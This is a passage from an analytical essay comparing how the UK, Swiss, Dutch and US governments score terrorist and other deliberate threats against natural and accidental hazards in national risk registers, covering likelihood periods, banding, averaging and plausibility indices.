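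On this view, a 40% chance of an attempt summarises the defender's evidence, including any uncertainty about the attacker's plans, without assuming that terrorists behave randomly. In the example of plans A and B, a defender who realised that the attacker could investigate B would put the chances of the two attacks at 40% and 60%, and would protect against both. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's choices and future information with decision trees or game theory, but they object that analysts often ask experts for a single number instead.

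Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove that the critics' methods would work for real terrorism risks. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points seem right. The examples show that the formula can lead to the wrong choice of defence, but not how often it does.

Brown and Cox also argue that experts are bad at predicting what other countries, combatants and political leaders will do. They cite research published by Philip Tetlock in 2005 as evidence that such forecasts tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. If this applied to UK intelligence analysts, their judgements of intent would be close to worthless, but it may not apply, because an analyst with secret information about a particular group is in a better position than someone forecasting world politics in general.

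How much this matters for the UK depends on how officials use the scores. The US methods were for dividing money between possible targets, which is where attackers' ability to switch targets causes the most trouble. UK ministers would have the same problem if they used the register to decide whether to protect power stations or waterworks. The objection is weaker when the aim is to prepare for consequences that attacks and accidents share. Brown and Cox themselves recommend spending less effort on guessing where attackers will strike and more on helping infrastructure keep working through any disruption or recover quickly from it.

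### What the government withholds from the public register

People outside government can check only part of this work. The public register leaves out some sensitive risks, describes others without scores, and groups some together on the chart. In 2026 the UK government acknowledged that it had not published or individually listed some highly sensitive areas related to conflict and global instability.

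Grouping hides the differences between similar attacks. In the UK government's 2025 edition, conventional attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear and fuel supply infrastructure each have their own summary, but the chart has a single point for conventional attacks on infrastructure. A gas company can therefore read about the attack it should prepare for, but can't tell from the chart whether officials think it is more likely than an attack on the electricity grid. Because the point is an average, the most dangerous attack in the group could be well above it.

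Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks share one summary but have three points on the chart, for smaller, medium and larger attacks. The 2025 register rated the impact of smaller attacks as limited, medium attacks as moderate and larger attacks as catastrophic. It gave both smaller and medium attacks a likelihood of 5–25%. Grouping the attacks this way gives planners some idea of the range without revealing which weapons the government is most worried about.

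Two of the five conflict entries in 2025 have no point on the chart: a conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories, and an attack on a NATO ally or deployed UK forces. In 2023 the government gave a malicious drone incident a 0.2–1% likelihood and a moderate impact. In 2025 it kept the entry but removed the chart showing this score, without giving a reason in its table of changes.

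Secrecy could stop attackers from using the register to choose the attacks most likely to succeed. But it also makes the scores harder to check, and it can weaken deterrence. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about defences may deter attackers by showing that a plan would probably fail. A government might therefore do well to publicise strong defences and keep quiet about weak ones, although attackers could then draw conclusions from what it left out.

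## Placing threats and hazards on one chart

The UK government plots threats and hazards on a single chart of likelihood against impact. In 2023 the Cabinet Office said that using the same 1 to 5 scale for both allows "like-for-like comparison between risks". In its 2026 guide, the government made the stronger claim that officials assess every risk "in the same way", so that businesses and emergency planners can compare threats accurately and decide what to do first. Yet the likelihood scores still cover two years for threats and five for hazards.

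### One chart, then two, then one again

The UK government has changed its approach twice. Its first register, in 2008, put attacks, accidents and natural events on one chart, with "relative likelihood" on one axis. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) kept the single chart and said readers could compare risks on a "broadly like for like basis". It also warned that an exact comparison was impossible, because each point on the chart loosely represented several classified risks.

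Two years later the government split the chart. In the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012), the chart for hazards had a numerical scale, from less than a 1 in 2,000 chance over five years to more than 1 in 2. The chart for attacks showed "relative plausibility" from low to high, without numbers. Officials warned that the two scales were not directly comparable, since an attack with high plausibility did not necessarily have a better than even chance of happening. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) says the government split the chart because officials used different methods to estimate the two kinds of likelihood.

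Officials had also used different methods for attacks and hazards in 2010. In both editions, they judged attacks by intent, capability and vulnerability, and described this as more subjective than the method for hazards. The split therefore seems to reflect more caution about presentation rather than a new way of estimating.

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) still used two charts, but the 2020 edition returned to one. By then officials were combining intent, capability and vulnerability into a percentage, which the UK government described as comparable with the likelihood of a hazard. The percentage lets them plot an attack on the same chart as a flood, but it doesn't add any evidence about the attacker.

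| Edition | Charts | Scale for attacks | Period for attacks | Period for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | One | Relative likelihood | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2012 and 2017 | Two | Plausibility | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2020 | One | Percentage | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2023, 2025 and 2026 | One | Percentage | 2 years | 5 years |

The 2020 chart was arguably the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because it gave every risk a yearly percentage likelihood. In 2023 the government adopted different periods for threats and hazards, so the chart no longer had this common basis.

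It also kept the same five likelihood bands, which makes the 2020 and 2023 charts hard to compare. Suppose an attack and an industrial accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. Both would have scored 3 in 2020. In 2023 the attack would still score 3, because its chance over two years is 4%. The accident would score 4, because its chance over five years is 9.6%. The accident would now look more likely than the attack, although neither risk had changed.

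### Two years for threats, five for hazards

A formula converts a two-year chance into a five-year one, provided that the chance of an attack stays constant. If the chance of an attack in two years is p, the chance of no attack is 1 − p. Five years is two and a half times as long, so the chance of no attack in five years is (1 − p)^2.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^2.5. The table shows the effect on the scores.

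| Chance over two years | Score | Chance over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 3% | 3 | 7.3% | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 23% | 4 |
| 12% | 4 | 27% | 5 |

Any threat with a chance above about 10.9% over two years would be in the top band if it were scored over five years, as hazards are. Most of the 5–25% band is above that level, so the chart tends to understate how likely threats are compared with hazards.

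On the 2026 chart, for example, deliberate disruption of UK space systems is in the same box as severe space weather, with a significant impact and a 5–25% likelihood. If both likelihoods were 12%, the attack would be more than twice as likely in any given year, at about 6.2% compared with 2.5% for the space weather.

This can mislead careful readers. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, a news article about the 2023 register, reported that cyber attacks on infrastructure (5–25%) were less likely than a technological failure in the systems that process financial transactions (over 25%). But the first figure covers two years and the second five. If the two-year figure for cyber attacks was above 10.9%, the likelihood over five years would be above 25%, putting both risks in the top band.

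Local planners can also easily omit the periods when they reuse the scale. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a chart from a local resilience forum, puts terrorist attacks and hazards on the same grid. Its likelihood axis shows the national percentages but not the periods they cover.

#### Why the conversion is doubtful for threats

The formula works reasonably well for something like a solar storm, which is about as likely next year as in four years' time. It is much less reliable for an attack, where the five-year chance could be anywhere from the two-year chance to 100%.

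Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foreign government has decided to attack the UK's satellites. If it has, there is a 60% chance that it will succeed within two years; otherwise there will be no attack. The two-year chance of a successful attack is therefore 20% × 60%, or 12%. Over five years, a government that has decided to attack would have about a 90% chance of success, but there is still only a 20% chance that such a government exists. The five-year chance is therefore 18%, and the score stays at 4. The formula gives 27%, which is too high because two years without an attack would be evidence that nobody was planning one.

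It could just as easily give too low a figure for an attack that takes years to prepare, because most of the danger would come after the two-year period.

Converting in the other direction would be safer. Officials can estimate many hazards over any period, so they could publish a two-year figure for each hazard beside the five-year one. A flood with a 20% chance over five years has about an 8.5% chance over two. Readers could then compare it with an attack without guessing what a hostile government will want in 2031. Engineers planning flood defences would still have the five-year figure.

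Other critics say the periods are too short for any kind of risk. Resilience First (2021), an organisation that promotes business resilience, repeated University of Cambridge researchers' criticism of the one-year period in the 2020 register and its treatment of emerging risks. ICPEM, a professional body for emergency managers, made a similar complaint about the two- and five-year periods in 2023, especially for hazards that climate change will make worse. Longer periods would help with risks that take years to prevent, but for attacks, officials would have to guess the intentions of governments and groups that may not exist yet.

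### How wide bands hide differences

Each likelihood band covers roughly a fivefold range, and the impact bands are similarly wide. The Cabinet Office chose these logarithmic scales to fit very large differences on one chart. On a linear scale from 0% to 100%, nearly all of the register's rare disasters would be bunched near 0%.

The disadvantage is that two risks in the same box can be very different. An event with a 5% chance of costing £1 billion has an expected cost of £50 million. An event with a 25% chance of costing £10 billion has an expected cost of £2.5 billion, which is 50 times as much. Both could score 4 for likelihood and 4 for economic cost. Yet events with chances of 24% and 26% get different likelihood scores, although they are almost equally likely.

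Risks in neighbouring boxes are also hard to compare. Suppose an attack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for economic cost, while a flood scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for cost. The attack's expected cost could be from £5 million to £250 million, and the flood's from £10 million to £500 million. The scores alone don't show which is worse, even before allowing for the different periods.

Cox, who criticised the "threat × vulnerability × consequence" formula, also showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such charts can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent risks tend to be mild and severe risks rare, a chart can even lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

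For example, suppose a chart scores probability and harm from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. Risks that are high on only one scale count as medium, and risks that are low on both count as low. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a harm of 0.05 would be medium, with an expected harm of 0.035. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 would be low, although its expected harm is 0.14, four times as much.

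National risks partly fit this pattern. The Record noted that the most likely risks in the 2023 register were not the most damaging, and the most damaging were not very likely. Cox's objection applies most directly to charts that give each box an overall rating, such as Staffordshire Prepared's, which sorts its 25 boxes into low, moderate, severe and critical.

More precise scores would solve this only if officials had the evidence to support them. They could publish the percentage itself for a flood on a well-measured river, but a wide band better reflects the uncertainty about an attack that has never happened.

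### How averages hide the worst attacks

In the 2023 register, the government scored cyber attacks on infrastructure as a group, averaging them to a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. The Record pointed out that one attack in this group could shut down the whole national electricity transmission system, cutting off everyone without a backup generator. The government scored a failure of that system separately and rated its impact as catastrophic. An attack that caused such a failure would presumably be catastrophic too, but someone who looked only at the chart would see a moderate risk.

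The average is especially misleading because the scales are logarithmic. Suppose one attack would kill 2,000 people and another would kill five. They would score 5 and 1 for deaths. The average score is 3, which corresponds to 41–200 deaths, but the average number of deaths is about 1,000.

The averaged point might not resemble any real attack. If one attack is very likely but minor (5 for likelihood and 1 for impact) and another is very unlikely but catastrophic (1 and 5), they average 3 on both scales. A planner who relied on that average would prepare for a moderately likely, moderately harmful attack, which isn't in the group.

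The average likelihood also does not show the chance that at least one of the attacks will happen, which depends on how many attacks the group contains.

The government used to guard against some of this. In 2017 the Cabinet Office wrote that it positioned each group by estimate, "taking care not to undervalue the most serious risks". In 2020 it switched to a plain average, which is easier to explain and leaves less room for arbitrary choices but gives the worst attack no extra weight.

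Secrecy is a reasonable argument for grouping attacks, but it doesn't require averaging them. The government could draw a line from the least to the most harmful attack in each group, much as it already shows uncertainty on the charts for individual risks. Readers would know that a group contained a catastrophic attack without being told which one. They might guess the attack on the electricity system, but the register already describes that scenario.

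### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations, including government departments and local resilience forums, and studied how companies such as Shell and National Grid plan for an uncertain future. Some of those it consulted said scoring such different risks was like "comparing apples and oranges". Local planners also found it hard to apply international and security risks to their own areas.

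The Academy made 13 recommendations and later reported that the government had implemented many of them for the next assessment. It didn't list which ones, but the published registers partly show this.

| Recommendation | Evidence from later publications |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately | Adopted in 2023, with a separate analysis in 2025 |
| Consider a range of scenarios for each risk | Partly adopted; the 2026 register still has one pandemic entry |
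| Stop using likelihood as the main way to set priorities | No clear change; the 2026 guide ranks risks by likelihood and impact together |
| Review each risk as often as it needs | Adopted by 2025 |
| Involve more outside experts | At least partly adopted; expert groups reviewed each theme for the 2023 register |
| Review how much of the assessment is secret | Unclear; the 2023 register followed the classified version more closely, but still grouped sensitive risks |
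| Test a chart of impact against preparedness | No sign of it in the public register |

The Academy observed that the risk of flooding changes more slowly than a two-year review cycle, while cyber risks change much faster. This is a good reason to reassess cyber attacks more often, but the recommendation about reviewing risks doesn't support using different periods for threats and hazards. Officials could reassess cyber attacks every month and floods every five years, and still publish the chance of each over the same two years.

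#### Replacing likelihood with preparedness

The Academy's most radical proposal was to replace likelihood on the chart with preparedness. Officials would imagine several versions of each risk and estimate the harm each version would do without any preparation. They would then assess how well the country could prevent the harm, respond to it and recover. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. The Academy tried the idea on a flooding scenario with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency.

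This would avoid much of the difficulty of comparing threats with hazards, because a shortage of water tankers would count as a weakness no matter what had cut off the water supply. Officials could also measure progress, because the risk would move across the chart as a city bought more tankers.

The Academy's chart could also help with risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because officials could show that such a risk needed attention without estimating its likelihood precisely. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the country was likely to be poorly prepared for these risks.

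The Academy accepted that likelihood would still matter for natural hazards with good records, and for emergencies where the government can't expand its response quickly. It also warned that officials would have to score preparedness consistently across very different risks, and that the government shouldn't cut funding for a likely risk just because preparations for it were already good.

A public chart of preparedness would also show attackers where the country was least ready. The government would probably have to keep many of the scores for malicious threats secret or group them, and grouping would bring back the problem of averages.

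### The case for a rough chart

In *National risk registers* (2012), Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argued that risk registers make political judgements about danger look scientific. In their view, this discourages political debate about national security and makes insecurity seem permanent.

A single chart can be criticised for giving threat scores false authority, because a point for a terrorist attack looks as objective as a point for a flood. But ministers would have to choose between counter-terrorism and flood defences even without a chart, and outsiders would then have less to criticise. The problem is a stronger argument for showing the uncertainty than for abandoning the comparison.

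Threats and hazards still get compared when they are on separate charts. In 2012 the Cabinet Office told planners to give the same priority to any risk in the top right quarter of either chart, even though it had just explained that the scales were not comparable. In effect, it treated high plausibility as equal to high likelihood without saying why.

Emergency planners often need only a rough comparison. A local forum with dozens of risks and time for a few exercises a year needs a shortlist of risks to rehearse. Its choice may well depend on whether an attack has a 0.1% or a 15% chance, but probably not on whether the chance is 10% or 15%. The chart can show the larger difference.

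The different periods also matter less when the scores are further apart. At a constant rate, converting a threat from two years to five raises its score by one point at most. A threat that scores one point less than a hazard may therefore be the more likely of the two. For example, a threat with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, but its five-year chance is almost 10%, while a hazard with a 6% chance over five years scores 4. If the hazard scores two points more, the conversion can't reverse the order, although a poor estimate of the attacker's intentions still could.

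## How Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada and Norway score deliberate acts

Governments that list attacks alongside floods must decide how to treat attacks that have no usable frequency. The UK government turns its judgements about attackers into a percentage, while Switzerland's civil protection office scores how plausible an attack is and plots the result on a separate chart. The comparison below is mainly with Switzerland. It only outlines the Dutch assessment and does not describe how Canada or Norway score deliberate acts.

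### Why Switzerland gives attacks no frequency

In February 2026 the Swiss government published the fourth edition of its national risk analysis. It covers 44 "hazards", a word Swiss officials use for attacks as well as accidents. Eleven of the 44 are deliberate: eight kinds of terrorist attack, a cyber attack, civil unrest and armed conflict.

The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026) gives reasons for not estimating how often deliberate acts happen. Attackers are unpredictable, their willingness to act changes, and they respond to new security measures. Threats also change quickly, and there are too few past cases for useful statistics. The office cites Brown and Cox, who criticised the use of probabilities in terrorism risk analysis.

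Switzerland was already rating deliberate acts by plausibility in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risikobericht 2012* (2012 risk report). The UK government also introduced a plausibility scale for attacks in 2012, but had replaced it with percentages by 2020. Switzerland kept plausibility and made the scoring more systematic in 2020. Before then, experts only estimated plausibility; now they also work through a fixed set of indicators. Swiss officials borrowed parts of this approach from the UK and Singapore, and developed it with their intelligence service and federal police.

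### How the Swiss score hazards

For a non-malicious hazard, officials estimate how often, on average, an event as bad as the scenario would happen. Models provide a first estimate for earthquakes and heat waves, and engineers can analyse how a nuclear plant might fail. For hazards without such estimates, officials rely on a workshop of six to 25 experts.

The experts combine their estimates using the Delphi method. Each expert writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. The people with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasoning first, and then anyone can revise their estimate. If the group still can't agree, the organisers take an average.

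The result falls into one of eight frequency classes, from at least once in 30 years to less than once in 30,000 years. These classes distinguish very rare events better than the UK scale does. An event that happens once in 4,000 years and one that happens once in 40,000 years would both get the lowest likelihood score in the UK, but they are two classes apart in Switzerland.

### How the Swiss score plausibility

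For a deliberate act, the experts consider four indicators:

- intelligence, meaning signs that someone intends to carry out this attack or a similar one
- past events, meaning similar attacks anywhere in the world, including foiled ones
- technical feasibility, which covers the equipment, materials and knowledge that the attack requires
- operational feasibility, which covers the people, money, organisation, training and time

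They combine the first two indicators into a score from 1 to 5 for intent and ability, and the other two into a score from 1 to 5 for feasibility. The plausibility index is the average of these two scores. The methodology mentions an evaluation system for combining each pair but does not set out its rules.

| Index | Class | Signs of intent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highly plausible | Undeniable | Easy |
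| 4 or 4.5 | Plausible | Undeniable to clear | Easy to challenging |
| 3 or 3.5 | Quite plausible | Clear to none | Easy to complex |
| 2 or 2.5 | Somewhat plausible | Clear to none | Challenging to complex |
| 1 or 1.5 | Hardly plausible | None | Complex |

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection is more open than the UK government about who makes each judgement. The Federal Intelligence Service alone scores the intelligence indicator for terrorist attacks, and scores it jointly with military intelligence for armed conflict. The federal police score it for civil unrest, and the National Cyber Security Centre scores it for cyber attacks. The other experts in the workshop can therefore debate the other three indicators, but have to accept the agencies' score for this one.

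Participants in further workshops then compare the results across scenarios. In 2020 the workshops covered only the deliberate acts, but in the latest edition they covered all 44 hazards. Participants can correct a score that looks out of line with the others, but only by one unit in either direction, which prevents large changes without good evidence.

#### Problems with the average

A score of 3 can describe very different situations. Intent might score 5 and feasibility 1 if a group is clearly determined to carry out an extremely difficult attack. Or intent might score 1 and feasibility 5 if the attack is easy but nobody seems to want to carry it out. The first case calls for watching the group and the second for protecting the target, but someone who sees only the final index on the chart can't tell which is needed.

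The average can also be too high, because an attack needs both intent and feasibility. The Swiss experts validate the final index, so they may catch the most obvious errors.

The index can also mislead because its two halves need not refer to the same attacker. The intent indicator counts signs of intent "with or without the relevant ability", and the experts judge feasibility regardless of who would carry out the attack. Suppose a lone extremist wants to release a nerve agent, which a well-funded organisation could do but one person could not. The extremist raises the intent score, and the feasibility score is moderate because an organisation could do it. The attack may then look quite plausible even though nobody has both the desire and the means.

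Replacing percentages with a plausibility index also doesn't solve the problem, raised by Brown and Cox, that attackers can switch targets.

The Swiss dropped the scenario of an attack on a train carrying hazardous material from the latest edition. *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025*, the Federal Office for Civil Protection's main risk report, explains that trains carrying chlorine now travel more slowly and that their tank wagons are much harder to rupture. But an attacker who gives up on the train might choose a supermarket or an airport instead, which would make those attacks more plausible. The published method has no step for working out such effects.

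#### A snapshot that has to last five years

The plausibility index describes how plausible an attack was at the time of the analysis, in this case 2025. It has no equivalent of the UK's two-year window, so analysts don't have to guess what a hostile government will want in two years' time, but planners can't tell from the score how long it will stay valid.

The Swiss update their analysis about every five years and expect the results to stay relevant for five to ten. This is reasonable for earthquakes but harder to defend for attacks, because one of the official reasons for not giving attacks a frequency is that threats change quickly. A war or a new hacking tool could make a score out of date within months. UK officials can reassess an attack whenever the evidence changes, although the public has to wait for the next edition to see the result.

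### A cyber attack on the power grid

The Swiss outline a significant, a major and an extreme version of every hazard. They write a detailed scenario and estimate the likelihood and damage only for the major version. The extreme version would be catastrophic for the whole country and is "barely conceivable in Switzerland".

Officials argue that scoring every hazard at the same level makes the results comparable. They also say that very rare, extreme events can strongly influence priorities without helping emergency planners much in practice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the British government to consider a wider range of scenarios, and the Swiss approach partly does this. But for cyber attacks, it matters a great deal which version of a scenario is scored.

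#### The attack that has a score

In the major scenario of *Cyberangriff* (2026), the Federal Office for Civil Protection's file on cyber attacks, a foreign state or organisation objects to something Switzerland has done, such as the result of a sensitive referendum, and attacks in three waves over about five months. The scenario doesn't involve the power grid.

The attackers first take over media websites and use them to spread false information. They then flood government websites with traffic and send staff emails containing ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Finally, they attack the financial sector. Most cash machines stop working properly, some shops can't take card payments for two days, and the stock exchange closes for two trading days.

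Nobody dies, but about four million people have trouble getting cash or making online payments for three days. The direct damage and the response cost about 870 million Swiss francs, and the economy loses another 1.7 billion francs in output.

Experts rated this scenario "somewhat plausible", the second-lowest class. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), a brochure for the public, says that individual cyber attacks are "highly plausible" and already happen regularly. In January 2025, for instance, hackers disrupted a Swiss bank's cash machines and, a few days later, federal government services for about 45 minutes. But combining many attacks across several sectors would be very difficult, and there was no concrete sign that anyone was likely to try. Experts presumably didn't choose the lowest class because of past attacks.

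The lower score makes sense, because a long campaign that requires many successful attacks must be less likely than any one of them. The score therefore depends heavily on how much officials put into the scenario. A single attack on one bank would be higher on the chart and further to the left, since it would be more plausible but do less damage. The Swiss government considers cyber attacks an increasing everyday risk, but someone who looks only at the chart could conclude that it isn't very worried about them.

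#### The attack that doesn't

The Swiss cyber scenario includes attacks on energy, telecommunications and transport only in its extreme version. In that version, attackers manipulate power supply control systems and cause physical damage, and defenders need weeks to develop countermeasures, if they can do so in time at all. Switzerland doesn't score this version's plausibility or estimate its damage.

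*Stromausfall* (2026), the Federal Office for Civil Protection's file on power outages, doesn't supply the missing score. It includes sabotage and cyber attacks among the possible causes, but the scenario that experts scored begins with severe thunderstorms on a working day in August. Much of the Swiss Plateau, the densely populated area between the Alps and the Jura, loses power, in places for up to four days. About 2.5 million people have no electricity for two days and 320 people die, some because emergency services can't reach them in time.

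The risk report estimates that this outage would happen about once in 30 years. That can't be taken as the frequency of a successful cyber attack on the grid. The armed conflict scenario also includes cyber attacks and sabotage, but its score covers a whole war. The Swiss analysis therefore has no separate likelihood or plausibility score for a cyber attack that cuts power.

An example with invented scores shows roughly how the Swiss would score a cyberattack. Suppose the National Cyber Security Centre finds some signs of intent, similar attacks have happened abroad, and the combined score for intent and ability is 3. If the attack would be difficult to organise and carry out, feasibility might score 2, and the index would be 2.5, or "somewhat plausible". If better hacking tools then raised feasibility to 4, the index would rise to 3.5, or "quite plausible". The index can therefore respond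 to a change in attackers' tools even if nobody knows how much more likely an attack has become. The UK's wide likelihood bands can hide such a change.

The outage file is still useful for planning, since hospitals need generators whatever cuts the power. But some of the damage depends on the cause. Officials expect the storm to do little harm to Switzerland's reputation abroad because it is a natural event. A successful attack could be much more embarrassing, and the attackers might strike again while engineers were restoring the supply.

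### One scale for damage and two for likelihood

The Swiss use the same method to estimate the damage from hazards and deliberate acts. They assess 12 kinds of harm, including deaths, lost output, interrupted supplies and loss of confidence in the government, and convert each into Swiss francs. A death counts as CHF 7.4 million, so the 320 deaths in the power outage add about CHF 2.4 billion. A day without drinking water counts as CHF 500 per person, so two days without it for 700,000 people add another CHF 700 million.

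Readers can therefore compare the damage from an attack and an accident. The cyber attack and the power outage cause similar financial losses, about CHF 2.6 billion and CHF 3.2 billion, but the outage is much worse overall because so many people die. Converting damage into money involves debatable choices, such as how to price a loss of trust, but officials publish the prices they use.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection states that the frequency of a hazard cannot be compared with the plausibility of a deliberate act, and therefore plots the two on separate charts. Because a hazard is rated in terms like "once in 30 years" and a deliberate act in terms like "somewhat plausible", readers are unlikely to repeat the mistake The Record made with the UK register, when it compared a two-year percentage with a five-year one.

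#### What is missing from the top ten

The disadvantage is clear in the public brochure, which ranks Switzerland's "top 10 risks" by expected loss per year (damage multiplied by frequency). The 11 deliberate acts have no frequency, so none of them can appear. The brochure describes pandemics and electricity shortages as by far the greatest risks to Switzerland, but the ranking covers only the other 33 hazards. The more detailed risk report explains the omission.

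The omission could matter a lot. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection, armed conflict would do more damage than any other scenario. A pandemic comes second. It is expected about once in 30 years and has an expected loss of about CHF 8.8 billion a year, which implies total damage of around CHF 260 billion. Even if an armed conflict happened only once in 1,000 years, its expected loss would therefore be more than CHF 260 million a year, about the same as for a power outage, which is fourth on the list.

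Swiss officials could reply that nobody knows whether to expect an armed conflict once in 100 years or once in 10,000. The expected loss would be more than CHF 2.6 billion a year in the first case and could be as little as CHF 26 million in the second, so any position in the ranking would be largely a guess. This is a good reason to leave armed conflict unranked. But officials could easily call the list "top 10 non-malicious risks", or print the most damaging deliberate acts beside it. The risk report already does something similar, with a separate ranking by damage alone that includes both kinds of risk.

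### Plausibility as an alternative to probability

Officials who score plausibility don't have to invent a number they can't support. A UK official who thinks an attack has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance must still choose a percentage, even if the government also publishes the uncertainty. Swiss experts instead answer questions that are easier to discuss, such as whether similar attacks have happened and how much equipment an attack would need.

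The methodology describes the plausibility classes as an ordinal scale, meaning that they rank attacks without showing how far apart they are. An index of 4 is higher than an index of 2 but doesn't mean that the attack is twice as likely. Yet the Federal Office for Civil Protection writes in its cyber attack file that plausibility multiplied by damage gives the risk, which treats the index like a probability.

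Multiplying an ordinal score in this way can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose attack A has an index of 4 and would cost CHF 5 billion, while attack B has an index of 2 and would cost CHF 20 billion. Multiplying gives 20 for A and 40 for B, so B looks worse. But if the real chances were 10% for A and 0.5% for B, the expected losses would be CHF 500 million for A and CHF 100 million for B. The chart of deliberate acts can reliably show which of two attacks is the greater risk only when one is both more plausible and more damaging than the other.

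Plausibility scores are also harder to test than probabilities. If officials gave each of 20 unrelated attacks a 10% chance and eight of them happened, the estimates would almost certainly have been too low. Officials can't test "somewhat plausible" this way. They could only check whether attacks with higher scores happened more often than those with lower ones. Major attacks are rare enough that either test could take decades, so the UK's advantage here is smaller in practice than in theory.

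The choice between the two approaches matters most when a government has to divide a budget. The Swiss figures imply that a project that made power outages 10% less frequent would save about CHF 26 million a year on average, which ministers can compare with the project's cost. If another project reduced the plausibility score of an attack from 3 to 2.5, nobody could say how much it would save.

Officials can use the Swiss damage figures without first estimating a probability. For example, a security programme that cost CHF 10 million a year and completely prevented the CHF 2.6 billion cyber attack would pay for itself if the chance of the attack was above about 0.4% a year, or once in 260 years. They would then only have to judge whether the attack was more likely than that, which is easier than choosing an exact figure. If they couldn't agree, they would at least know what they disagreed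 about.

The lack of a probability matters less for emergency planning. A hospital preparing for a chemical attack needs to know how many casualties to expect and what treatment they will need, and the Swiss scenarios are detailed enough to help with that. Switzerland's disaster medicine network used them to estimate numbers of casualties and deaths when it was reorganising.

### The Dutch assessment and Vlek's evaluation

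In 2007 the Dutch government approved a national safety and security strategy that covered both threats and hazards. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) describes the multi-criteria analysis behind it, which compares different risks by weighing several kinds of harm. Experts from different fields assess fictional but realistic scenarios, mainly qualitatively.

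Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, described the Netherlands and the UK as the leading countries in national risk assessment from 2007. By 2013, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States were also carrying out national assessments, and more than 100 Dutch or British provinces and counties had regional ones. Vlek noted that governments valued these assessments as a science-based way to set priorities, and evaluated the Dutch one using decision theory, the study of how to make good choices under uncertainty. Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink (2013) also contributed to the wider debate about the value of the Dutch method, in *What Can We Learn from the Evaluation of the Dutch National Risk Assessment?*

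### The Swiss and UK methods compared

| | Period | Measure of likelihood | Main evidence | Shared chart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss hazards | Average time between events | Frequency, in eight classes | Records, models and expert estimates | No |
| Swiss deliberate acts | Snapshot from 2025 | Plausibility index from 1 to 5 | Intelligence, past events and feasibility | No |
| UK hazards | Five years | Percentage, in five bands | Data, models and expert analysis | Yes |
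| UK threats | Two years | Percentage, in five bands | Intent, capability and vulnerability | Yes |

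## Natural, technological and human-caused hazards in US risk assessment

The UK and Switzerland divide emergencies into two groups, deliberate acts and everything else. US officials usually also separate accidents from natural events, giving three groups: natural hazards such as hurricanes, technological hazards such as dam failures, and human-caused incidents such as terrorist attacks.

The United States has not published a national risk register, although the president ordered one in March 2025. It has a process that states and communities use to assess their own risks, an index of natural disaster risk, and a largely classified national assessment from 2011. They treat accidents and attacks quite differently.

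### A separate category for accidents

States and communities use the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), explains the process in Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201. RAND, a research organisation, describes the THIRA as an all-hazards approach that covers natural hazards, technological hazards and human-caused incidents.

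The terms "technological" and "human-caused" are confusing because people can cause both kinds of hazard. If a worker causes a chemical leak by opening the wrong valve, the leak is a technological hazard in federal usage because it was an accident. It would be "human-caused" only if someone had caused it deliberately, as in sabotage.

This is clearer from the labels in DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), a public summary of the classified national assessment. DHS calls the second group "technological/accidental" and the third "adversarial/human-caused". All four descriptions in the second group begin with "accidental conditions". Eight of the ten in the third involve a "hostile non-state actor", and the other two are cyber attacks.

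| Group | Events in the 2011 assessment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9 | Earthquake; flood; influenza pandemic; space weather |
| Technological or accidental | 4 | Dam failure; chemical release; radiation from a damaged reactor core; accidental food contamination |
| Adversarial or human-caused | 10 | Armed assault; nuclear terrorism; deliberate food contamination; cyber attack on physical infrastructure |

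In UK terms, natural and technological hazards are both non-malicious, but there are practical reasons to keep them apart. A regulator can make a chemical company replace its old tanks but can't prevent a hurricane, and neglect can make accidents more likely. DHS warned in 2011 that ageing infrastructure might make technological accidents more frequent.

The line between natural and technological hazards is not always clear either. DHS listed an "unintentional introduction" of foot-and-mouth disease as a natural hazard, although a person might well bring the virus into the country by mistake. The 2011 list has no entry for a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, which the UK register treats as an accident.

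States don't all use the categories in the same way. Georgia's emergency management agency, GEMA, lists hazardous material spills and leaks as human-caused, along with radiological releases, whether "technical" or "hostile", and lists dam failure as technological. Calling such spills and releases human-caused is natural, but a count of Georgia's human-caused hazards would include accidents that federal officials would put in a different group.

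### From a list of hazards to capability targets

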